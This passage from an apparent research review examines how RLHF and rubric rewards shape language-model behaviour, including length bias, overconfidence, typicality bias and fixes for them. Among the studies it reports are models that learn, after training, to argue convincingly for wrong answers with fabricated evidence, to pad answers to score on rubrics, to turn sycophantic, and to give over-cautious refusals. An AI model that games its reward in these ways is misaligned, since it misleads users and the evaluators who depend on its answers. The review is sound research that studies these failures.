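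Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer. This means that a rater who cannot reliably detect errors will tend to reward a system for guessing over admitting that it doesn't know. It does not mean that people want falsehoods, since nobody told participants which answers were false. When the system refused some questions, participants did not consider its other answers any more accurate.

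A model can learn to guess without any preference data at all. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so even a 10% chance makes a guess worthwhile. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and subtracting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for guessing is then

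p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 50% sure would lose one point on average by guessing, and would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

The same reasoning applies to verifiable rewards that give no credit for admitting ignorance. If a model is trained on both preferences and verifiable rewards, its overconfidence can therefore come from raters, right-or-wrong grading, or both. Some length penalties also add to it.

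### Conventional answers

Preference data can also favour the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it to psychological research in which people tended to like what they had seen before and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. They express the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π₀(y | x) + noise

Here, r_true is how well answer y serves the task, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives that answer. A high probability means the answer resembles what people usually write. If α is positive, raters favour typical answers even when they are no better. An answer ten times less likely than another under the base model must have an r_true 2.3α higher to earn the same reward.

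To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer received the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

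The test is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but not that the whole preference is a bias, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity and completeness, and conventional wording is often easier to follow. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 cannot be used directly as α.

The effect on a trained model follows from the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Substituting the biased reward gives

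π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

Suppose a model tells one of two equally good jokes about coffee 60% of the time and the other 40%. With no typicality bias, training leaves these shares unchanged, whatever β is. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the more common joke's share rises to 69%. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the share rises to 92%. A weak KL penalty magnifies a mild preference here, as it does with length.

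In the extreme form of this, which researchers call mode collapse, a model keeps giving nearly the same answer. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that told the same joke all five times it was asked for one about coffee. Asking instead for five answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without further training. The model could still give other answers, but it rarely did so in response to an ordinary request.

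Preference training may not be the only cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that some model families lose the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also reports that outputs can be too varied, depending on the model and the data.

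A conventional answer is not necessarily shallow. If a question has a standard solution, that is usually what the user needs. Typicality bias works against depth when a less familiar analysis would be better but the advantage is too small to outweigh its unfamiliarity.

### What clinicians prefer

Medicine is a good test of whether experts reward caution, because a confident error can harm a patient. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians chose between answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote each one. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores meaning a clinically meaningful failure.

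Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between preference rank and the rate of harmlessness failures. If rank 1 is the most preferred model, preferred models failed more often. GPT-OSS 120B, the most preferred model, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B failed in only 6.8% but came second to last in preference among the twelve models with published results. But the preference scores and failure rates listed for those twelve models have a correlation of only −0.06, which indicates almost no relationship between preference and safety rather than a preference for unsafe models. The models also faced different mixes of cases, some of which included images, so even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret.

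The individual comparisons are more informative. In a subset of about 5,200, the same clinician had both chosen an answer and scored the pair.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians saw a difference in safety, they nearly always chose the safer answer. Some of this agreement may be a halo effect, in which clinicians give an answer they like higher scores on everything. Still, the agreement is hard to reconcile with a preference for unsafe answers. The larger problem is that when two answers had the same safety score, something else must have decided the choice.

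Elhassan and colleagues tested how well different sets of features predicted the choices. On a standard measure of fit (McFadden's pseudo-R²), accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. They call the second group "surface" features, but completeness as judged by a clinician partly measures content, since an answer that leaves out a necessary test is incomplete in a way that matters to the patient.

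Cautious behaviour predicted almost nothing, with a score of 0.0002. The researchers used text rules to detect refusals and escalation, such as referring the case to more urgent care. When they grouped answers by the length of the clinical question, neither behaviour appeared in more than 1.7% of answers in any group. Accuracy failures were much more common with longer questions (39% against 24%), but escalation rose only from 1.1% to 1.4%, and refusals fell slightly.

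Caution this rare cannot explain many choices, even if clinicians feel strongly about it, so the low score doesn't show that they are indifferent to it. Testing whether they are would require pairs of answers with the same clinical content, where only one includes advice to seek urgent care or a statement of what is uncertain.

### Raters, instructions and safety data

Conventional answers are the most likely of the four behaviours to come from raters' own preferences. Raters favoured typical text in a dataset without being asked to, and did so among answers they considered equally correct. They also seem to disfavour expressions of uncertainty, which makes trained models sound overconfident rather than more careful.

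Refusals come mainly from safety data. Users vote against them, often heavily, but a developer can outweigh those votes with separate judgments of harm. Human raters make those judgments too, so human preferences still play a part, but the developer asks these raters a different question. There is a similar but weaker case that instructions cause hedging, based largely on what the researchers who wrote the instructions suspect.

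## Whether preference training rewards deeper analysis

Raters can reward deeper analysis only if they recognise it, usually within a few minutes and sometimes outside their own field. Suppose two answers are equally long, 20% of raters notice that one has the better analysis, and the rest choose at random. The deeper answer wins 60% of comparisons, which gives it a reward lead of 0.405 under the Bradley-Terry model. Now suppose the shallower answer is longer, and raters who can't tell the difference in analysis choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The deeper answer then wins only 52% of comparisons, and its lead falls to 0.08. If those raters chose the longer answer 65% of the time, the deeper answer would win only 48% of comparisons and receive the lower reward.

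A good test of whether preference training rewards deeper analysis would need pairs of answers of similar length, ordinary raters' choices between them, and scores for correctness and coverage from experts with enough time to check the answers. If it does, training on the raters' choices should raise the experts' scores even when answers stay the same length. Most studies include only some of these elements. In PRISM, for example, participants judged longer answers to be more factual, but nobody checked whether they were.

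### Errors that raters overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from several models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, while another looked for specific errors. Refusals lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of text the user supplied lowered them much less.

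In a second experiment, a hidden instruction made the models sound either assertive or cautious. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
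| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The 300 answers covered five styles, so each of the researchers' figures comes from about 60 answers at most, and the differences between styles could be due to chance. The researchers could also see which style they were reading. But they found more errors than the crowdworkers in every style.

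Lack of time may explain much of this. Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received 60 pence per pair of answers and typically earned more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

Crowdworkers' overall impressions of an answer influenced their judgments of its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different question. Crowdworkers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

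Programmers can test an answer by running it, which should make errors easier to catch. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, with the accepted human answers to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. ChatGPT gave incorrect information in 52% of its answers, and 77% of its answers were wordier than the human ones.

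Twelve programmers then judged pairs of answers, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct, concise and useful. But they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. All twelve had tested code from at least one answer. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had made them believe a wrong answer.

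These programmers favoured the better source overall, so they recognised much of the difference in quality. Current models write far better code than GPT-3.5, so its error rate can't be used to estimate theirs. But as models improve, the remaining errors may be harder to find, and a fluent explanation could then mislead more people.

### Convincing arguments and correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote code that had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

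For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two reward models, one on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests per program.

The final evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program.

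| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human judgments that were wrong, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose after training, although correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they had not become less careful.

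After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, its fabricated evidence was more convincing, and its fallacies were subtler. Good analysis is also consistent and supported by relevant evidence, so a reader who can't check the passage has little basis for telling whether it is good analysis or a convincing argument for a wrong answer.

Researchers who later tried to build on this work found serious problems in its code. It cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, so the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. When the researchers reran the original training, the policy learned to give the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the limit on prompt length truncated about 30% of the problem descriptions.

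The critics then repeated the reading experiment with a reward model for general preferences, and gave the full passage to both that model and the policy. They also used a language model that could read longer texts and had it argue before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They then kept the other changes but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages can't be the only cause of the original result. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

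The original researchers replied that popular training software often shortens texts in this way. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

The human results still hold for the models the evaluators saw, because people did approve more wrong answers after training. But they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, since many developers would give the policy and the reward model the text they need. The missing text affects the programming result less, though that result depends on a reward based on only two easy tests. The rerun also supports the more hopeful conclusion that training can favour correct analysis when the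 reward model can check it.

### Expert raters

Hiring experts is one way to improve recognition. Hosking and colleagues directly compared experts with crowdworkers, but the tasks were fairly simple and the experts were the researchers themselves. The newer studies of professional answers did not aim to make this comparison. JudgmentBench asked lawyers to judge long legal documents, and the clinical study by Elhassan and colleagues used clinicians. Neither had crowdworkers choose between the same answers, so we don't know how large the experts' advantage is in law or medicine.

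The two studies suggest that expertise isn't enough to tell depth from length. The lawyers stopped favouring the document written to be excellent once the researchers reversed the difference in length, and the clinicians often saw no difference in accuracy between two answers. A useful next experiment would give experts and crowdworkers the same long answers, matched for length, and have other experts check the content without a time limit.

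### Rubrics as a substitute for preferences

Expertise can also be built into a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, before anyone compares answers. During training, an AI judge checks each answer against the list, and the result becomes the reward. The judge only has to decide whether an answer meets specific criteria, such as explaining a particular step, rather than recognise good analysis in general.

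Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on reference answers. Each had 7.5 criteria on average. In the simpler of their two scoring methods, the reward is

sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria have a weight of 0.9, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the mistake. In the other method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

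The second method worked better. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on an AI judge's overall rating without a rubric.

In a separate comparison on HealthBench, training with rubrics based on the reference answers scored 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them and 34.8% for rubrics written by people. An AI judge can therefore use expertise it may lack if someone puts that expertise into the reference answer or the rubric.

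Fixed rubrics are less suitable for research reports because their writers can't anticipate everything a good search might find. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to search the web and scientific papers and write reports with citations. A language model wrote the first rubric for each question after running its own search. During training, it compared several reports from the model being trained and added criteria for useful findings the rubric had missed.

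It also added negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look precise. The system kept the criteria on which the reports differed most, since a criterion that every report meets can't teach the policy anything. For each criterion, the judge gave 0, 0.5 or 1. The score was

sum of (weight × judgment) / sum of the positive weights

Negative criteria have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the score. This training raised the average score across four long-answer benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 scored by OpenAI's commercial research agent. Adding criteria during training accounted for up to two points of the gain.

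Those benchmarks use rubrics too, so the gain may reflect wider coverage as well as deeper analysis. Shao and colleagues also tested DR Tulu on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, which they prepared with medical experts. Systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini recovered more of the facts the experts had listed, while DR Tulu was competitive on the quality and synthesis of its evidence. However, a report could satisfy the synthesis measure with a single sentence about how its sources relate to each other.

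### Why adding up criteria rewards length

One question in the science data from Gunjal and colleagues asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. It also asks how emulsifiers could affect solubility. The question's rubric is worth 5.3 points with the weights used in training.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct conclusion (ethanol) | 1.0 |
| Explanation in terms of polarity | 1.0 |
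| Role of solubility constants | 0.7 |
| Effect of emulsifiers | 0.7 |
| Chemical properties of the acid and the solvents | 0.7 |
| No misuse of constants meant for ionic compounds | 0.9 |
| Extra examples or detail | 0.3 |

The one-sentence reference answer gives the correct conclusion and would earn 1.9 points (36%), for the conclusion and for avoiding the pitfall. An answer that also explained polarity would earn 55%. Giving more points for explanation is mostly fair, because the question asks for one. But a long answer that reached the wrong conclusion would still earn 4.3 points (81%) if it met every other criterion.

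The sum also encourages speculative additions. If one more sentence has a 20% chance of earning the 0.3 points for extra detail, it adds 0.2 × 0.3 / 5.3, or about one percentage point, to the expected reward. If it fails, there is usually no penalty. GRPO favours answers that score above their group's average, so even small gains can push the policy toward longer answers.

Criteria about pitfalls could limit this, but they have to name the mistake in advance. The HealthBench score stayed at 37.2% when Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from training. They suggest that useful pitfall criteria are hard for language models to write because writing them requires predicting how an answer will fail.

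### Measurements from 2026

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) classified nearly 13,000 criteria from medical and scientific rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a claim or that penalise unwanted content carried only 8.6%. For the physician-written criteria in HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

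Some of the criteria reward caution as well as content. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes one that checks whether the answer recommends consulting a healthcare provider, and notes that a standard disclaimer can satisfy it.

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on such rubrics and asked three leading AI models to compare its medical answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

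The answers also became much longer during training and contained more incorrect claims. Answers that met more content criteria tended to be longer, though this correlation doesn't prove that the criteria caused the growth. The judges without a rubric were AI models too, and they may have penalised length too heavily, as some recent reward models do.

When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge that Gunjal and colleagues had also used, scored the medical answers during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's common mistakes included giving full credit to answers that met half of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. A weak judge can therefore reward answers that only appear to contain the analysis the rubric asks for.

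*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the problem lies in the criteria, the length or the way scores are added up. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case. Appropriateness uses separate criteria, which physicians had agreed on, about whether the answer gets the main decision right and communicates it clearly. An AI judge scored both out of 100.

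| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that also name serious failures | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training the model on the sum of the criteria scores made its answers four times as long and cut their appropriateness by more than half. The trained model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

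The tighter limit shortened answers by 42% but barely improved appropriateness. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from much shorter ones. But the rewritten groups' answers were more than three times as long as the original model's and clearly more appropriate than the shortened ones, so length alone can't explain the loss.

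All-or-nothing groups help because points for easy criteria can't make up for missing an important one. In the boric acid example, suppose one group contains the conclusion, the explanation of polarity, the chemical properties and the pitfall, worth 3.6 points in total. The long answer with the wrong conclusion would lose all 3.6 points, and its score would fall from 81% to 32%. The one-sentence answer would score zero because it explains nothing, so grouping can penalise thin answers as well as wrong ones.

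The researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases to see how different changes affected the total reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

In science, where criteria often require a derivation, naming an item without working through it did not detectably raise the reward. A rubric can therefore require analysis if its criteria call for a worked step instead of a mention. Even in science, though, adding correct material that no criterion required raised the reward by 10.8 points. Training on the sum did damage in some tasks, but it improved appropriateness by 16 points in creative and other writing tasks.

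Another approach is to penalize unnecessary text. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a second reward that requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and factually correct. On one set of medical questions, a model trained only for coverage beat the original model in 10.6% of comparisons, while a model trained with both rewards beat it in 68.0%. The second model's answers were shorter but covered about as much of the rubric, which means that much of the extra text from coverage-only training was not needed to meet the criteria.

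## Training methods that shorten answers, and their side effects

Ryu and colleagues shortened answers by rewarding text that was both necessary and correct, which requires a judge that can check every part of an answer. Most corrections for length are easier to apply because they only need a count of words, tokens or characters. But padding, safety warnings and steps in an argument all add to that count, so training may remove any of them.

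### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction changes the reward to

corrected reward = reward − α × length

R-DPO builds the same penalty into DPO. α is hard to choose because reward models score answers on different scales, so a penalty that cancels one model's length bias may barely affect another's scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied a penalty of 0.001 per character to 33 reward models. The penalty made them more accurate on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. But the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, and some reward models were left with a bias toward short answers.

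The right length penalty can also change during training. It depends on how reward and length vary together in the policy's answers, and that relationship changes as the policy learns (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *ODIN*).

A length penalty doesn't correct a reward model's other flaws. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which Miao and colleagues trained three open models using PPO with a fixed length penalty. The answers still did worse in GPT-4's evaluations late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. A length penalty might encourage refusals because they are short. However, Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and didn't compare them with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

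### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

A reward model normally ends in a single layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. The reward model in *ODIN* has two heads, one for length and one for quality. During training, the sum of their scores has to predict the raters' choices. An added term in the training loss pushes the heads apart:

length loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

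Training minimizes this loss, so the length head's score comes to track length and the quality head's score stops correlating with length. Another term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal, which encourages them to use different features. The length head can then account for choices raters made because of length, so the quality head doesn't have to. The researchers discard the length head before reinforcement learning.

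They trained this reward model and an ordinary one on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, an open collection of human conversations and ratings.

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between reward and length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

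The correlation with length almost disappeared, with little loss of accuracy. But when people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head was still wrong more often than right. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The quality head can still favor longer answers because the training loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, not between answers to the same prompt.

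The policies still improved. The researchers trained many policies with different settings and compared the best results at each average length, using GPT-4 as the judge. At 210 tokens or more, policies trained with the quality head beat those trained with the ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary model's reward. Eight college students compared answers from policies of similar length and also preferred those trained with the quality head.

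### Removing the length trend after training

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They score a large batch of answers and estimate the average reward at each length. They then subtract the average for each answer's length from its score.

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to an answer of 800 characters and 2.4 to one of 1,600. If answers of about 800 characters average 1.5 and those of about 1,600 average 2.1, subtracting the average for each length gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

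To estimate the averages, the researchers fit a line around each length, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. Together, the lines form a curve, so the method can handle a reward that rises with length at first and then levels off. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Across the 33 reward models, the average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 2.93 points with the method alone and 3.11 points with an added length penalty. Reward models that already had little length bias changed little.

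Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. With uncorrected scores, DPO lengthened a Llama 3 model's answers from 1,967 characters to about 2,400, and a Gemma 2 model's from 1,521 to more than 2,100. The correction prevented most of this growth and raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 points for Gemma, compared with DPO on uncorrected scores.

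The method assumes that, on average, the answers' true quality doesn't depend on their length. If the longer answers in the batch really are better, the correction removes the reward they deserve along with the bias. Huang and colleagues let users apply only part of the correction, but users must still decide how much of the relationship between length and reward is bias.

Zhao and colleagues apply a similar idea while training the reward model. They fit a curve of reward against length and train the model to depend less on length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this method produced shorter answers and higher length-controlled win rates in all seven reported settings.

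### Training on pairs that separate length from content

Another approach is to train the reward model on counterfactual pairs that separate length from content. Some pairs express the same content at two lengths, which teaches the reward model not to score an answer higher just for being longer. Others differ in content but have similar lengths, so length can't explain why one answer is preferred.

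Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, added counterfactual pairs to the reward model's training data and then trained a small Llama-type model with PPO. Lamparth and colleagues report that the length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for PPO with an ordinary reward model, and that the answers were shorter. Kim and colleagues also tested the reward model's accuracy, but only on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that had simply learned to prefer short answers would do well on that test.

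In length-conditioned training, a reward model compares the same answer under different prompts, so it can learn that length matters when the user has asked for a particular length. For example, a 300-word explanation may be a good answer to an ordinary question but a bad one if the user asked for at most 100 words. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. After PPO, the policy trained with their reward model did better than one trained with an ordinary reward model. Unlike a fixed penalty, this method can reward a long answer when a user asks for one. It is less clear how much it helps when the prompt doesn't mention length, as most prompts presumably don't.

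### When a longer answer is better

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a correction should depend on the prompt, because some questions need a long answer. They tested two uniform corrections on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer: balancing the training data, as Singhal and colleagues did, and using the two-headed reward model from *ODIN*. Both more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts.

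Their alternative also has two heads, but it keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. They trained a policy with each correction on WebGPT questions and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those from ordinary PPO. The remaining comparisons were ties. Lamparth and colleagues reported these figures.

| Correction | Average answer | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
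| Balanced training data | 125 tokens | 25% | 45% |
| Length head discarded | 206 tokens | 28% | 31% |
| Length head weighted by prompt | 228 tokens | 37% | 28% |

Ordinary PPO lengthened answers from the starting model's 198 tokens to 261. Balancing the data made answers shorter than the starting model's, and GPT-4o rated them much lower. The adaptive method performed best, with answers 13% shorter than ordinary PPO's.

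A judge that favours length would also favour the adaptive method over the other two corrections, so part of its lead may come from that bias. Discarding the length head did better in the original experiments, which compared policies at equal lengths, whereas Bu and colleagues compared them after the same number of training steps. Each result comes from a single run. The evidence for adaptive correction is promising but thin, and the strongest evidence is that uniform corrections failed on questions that needed long answers.

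### Reward bias substitution

Even a successful correction for length bias can make a policy worse in another way, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. A reward model usually has several flaws, and a policy can gain reward from any of them. When longer answers stop earning more reward, training pushes the policy harder toward whatever else raises the score.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with GRPO on everyday prompts. The reward was a Skywork reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ and tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself. On TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct.

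| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length on everyday prompts | 192 tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stronger penalty shortened everyday answers by a sixth and reduced the number of trivia questions the policy answered correctly by more than a quarter. It also widened the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 24 points to 43. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so RLHF alone did not cause them. At λ = 4, the changes were in the same direction but too small to be certain.

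Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to how reward models score hedging. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to score confident statements higher, and a length penalty further encourages the policy to drop qualifications because they add words. This explains the rise in confidence, but that rise was only four points. Most of the widening of the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the fall in accuracy, and it is less obvious why dropping qualifications would make a model worse at recalling facts such as who wrote a book.

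The researchers did not test whether the preference for confidence had more influence on the penalised policies. They also did not measure how often those policies declined to answer, which would also lower accuracy, though they think this is an unlikely explanation. Results varied across the four runs at λ = 8, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. A 256-token limit during training probably restricted how much answers grew without a penalty. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious damage that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect, but it used only one policy and one reward model, so it can't establish how common this is.

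### Length and sycophancy

A length penalty might also make a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. An AI judge had labelled whether each answer endorsed the writer's behaviour.

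Answers that endorsed the post's writer were 124.5 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% interval 109 to 140), possibly because it takes more words to tell people tactfully that they were wrong and explain why. If so, a length penalty would penalize honest criticism more than agreement.

The link between answer length and sycophancy depends on how one measures sycophancy. In a separate query, the models gave a one-word verdict on each post, and whether that verdict sided with the writer had no reliable connection with the length of the full answer. The GRPO experiment did not show an increase in sycophancy either. When asked "are you sure?" after correct answers, the policies switched to a wrong answer 58% of the time without a penalty and 60% with the stronger one. The starting model already did this 65% of the time, which may have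 left little room for an increase.

Other work links sycophancy with long answers instead. Beigi and colleagues (2026), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other. Shorter answers may therefore be more or less sycophantic depending on the kind of answer, so developers can't assume either.

### Why reward-model benchmarks cannot detect substitution

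A benchmark such as RewardBench tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark records the true quality of every answer.

The reason follows from the formula for how much a trait changes under a KL penalty. If a correction removes s × length from the reward, and traits vary together along bell curves, the average of any other trait changes by

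change = −s × covariance of the trait with length / β

Training a model to give shorter answers also changes other traits, according to how they covary with length in the starting model's own answers. It weakens traits that usually accompany long answers and strengthens those that usually accompany short ones.

The table simplifies the example in the proof. The reward is the sum of length, confident tone and quality, each with a standard deviation of 1. The correction removes length completely, and β is 1. The rows differ only in the starting model.

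| Correlation of length with confident tone | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confident tone | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so a fixed benchmark gives all four the same score. The training outcome depends on which traits accompany length in the starting model's answers, but the benchmark doesn't contain those answers. Adding test pairs helps only if they come from the model developers plan to train.

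Removing length from the reward usually changes how far apart the scores are, which affects training as a change in β would. Benchmarks that only check rankings also fail to measure this change.

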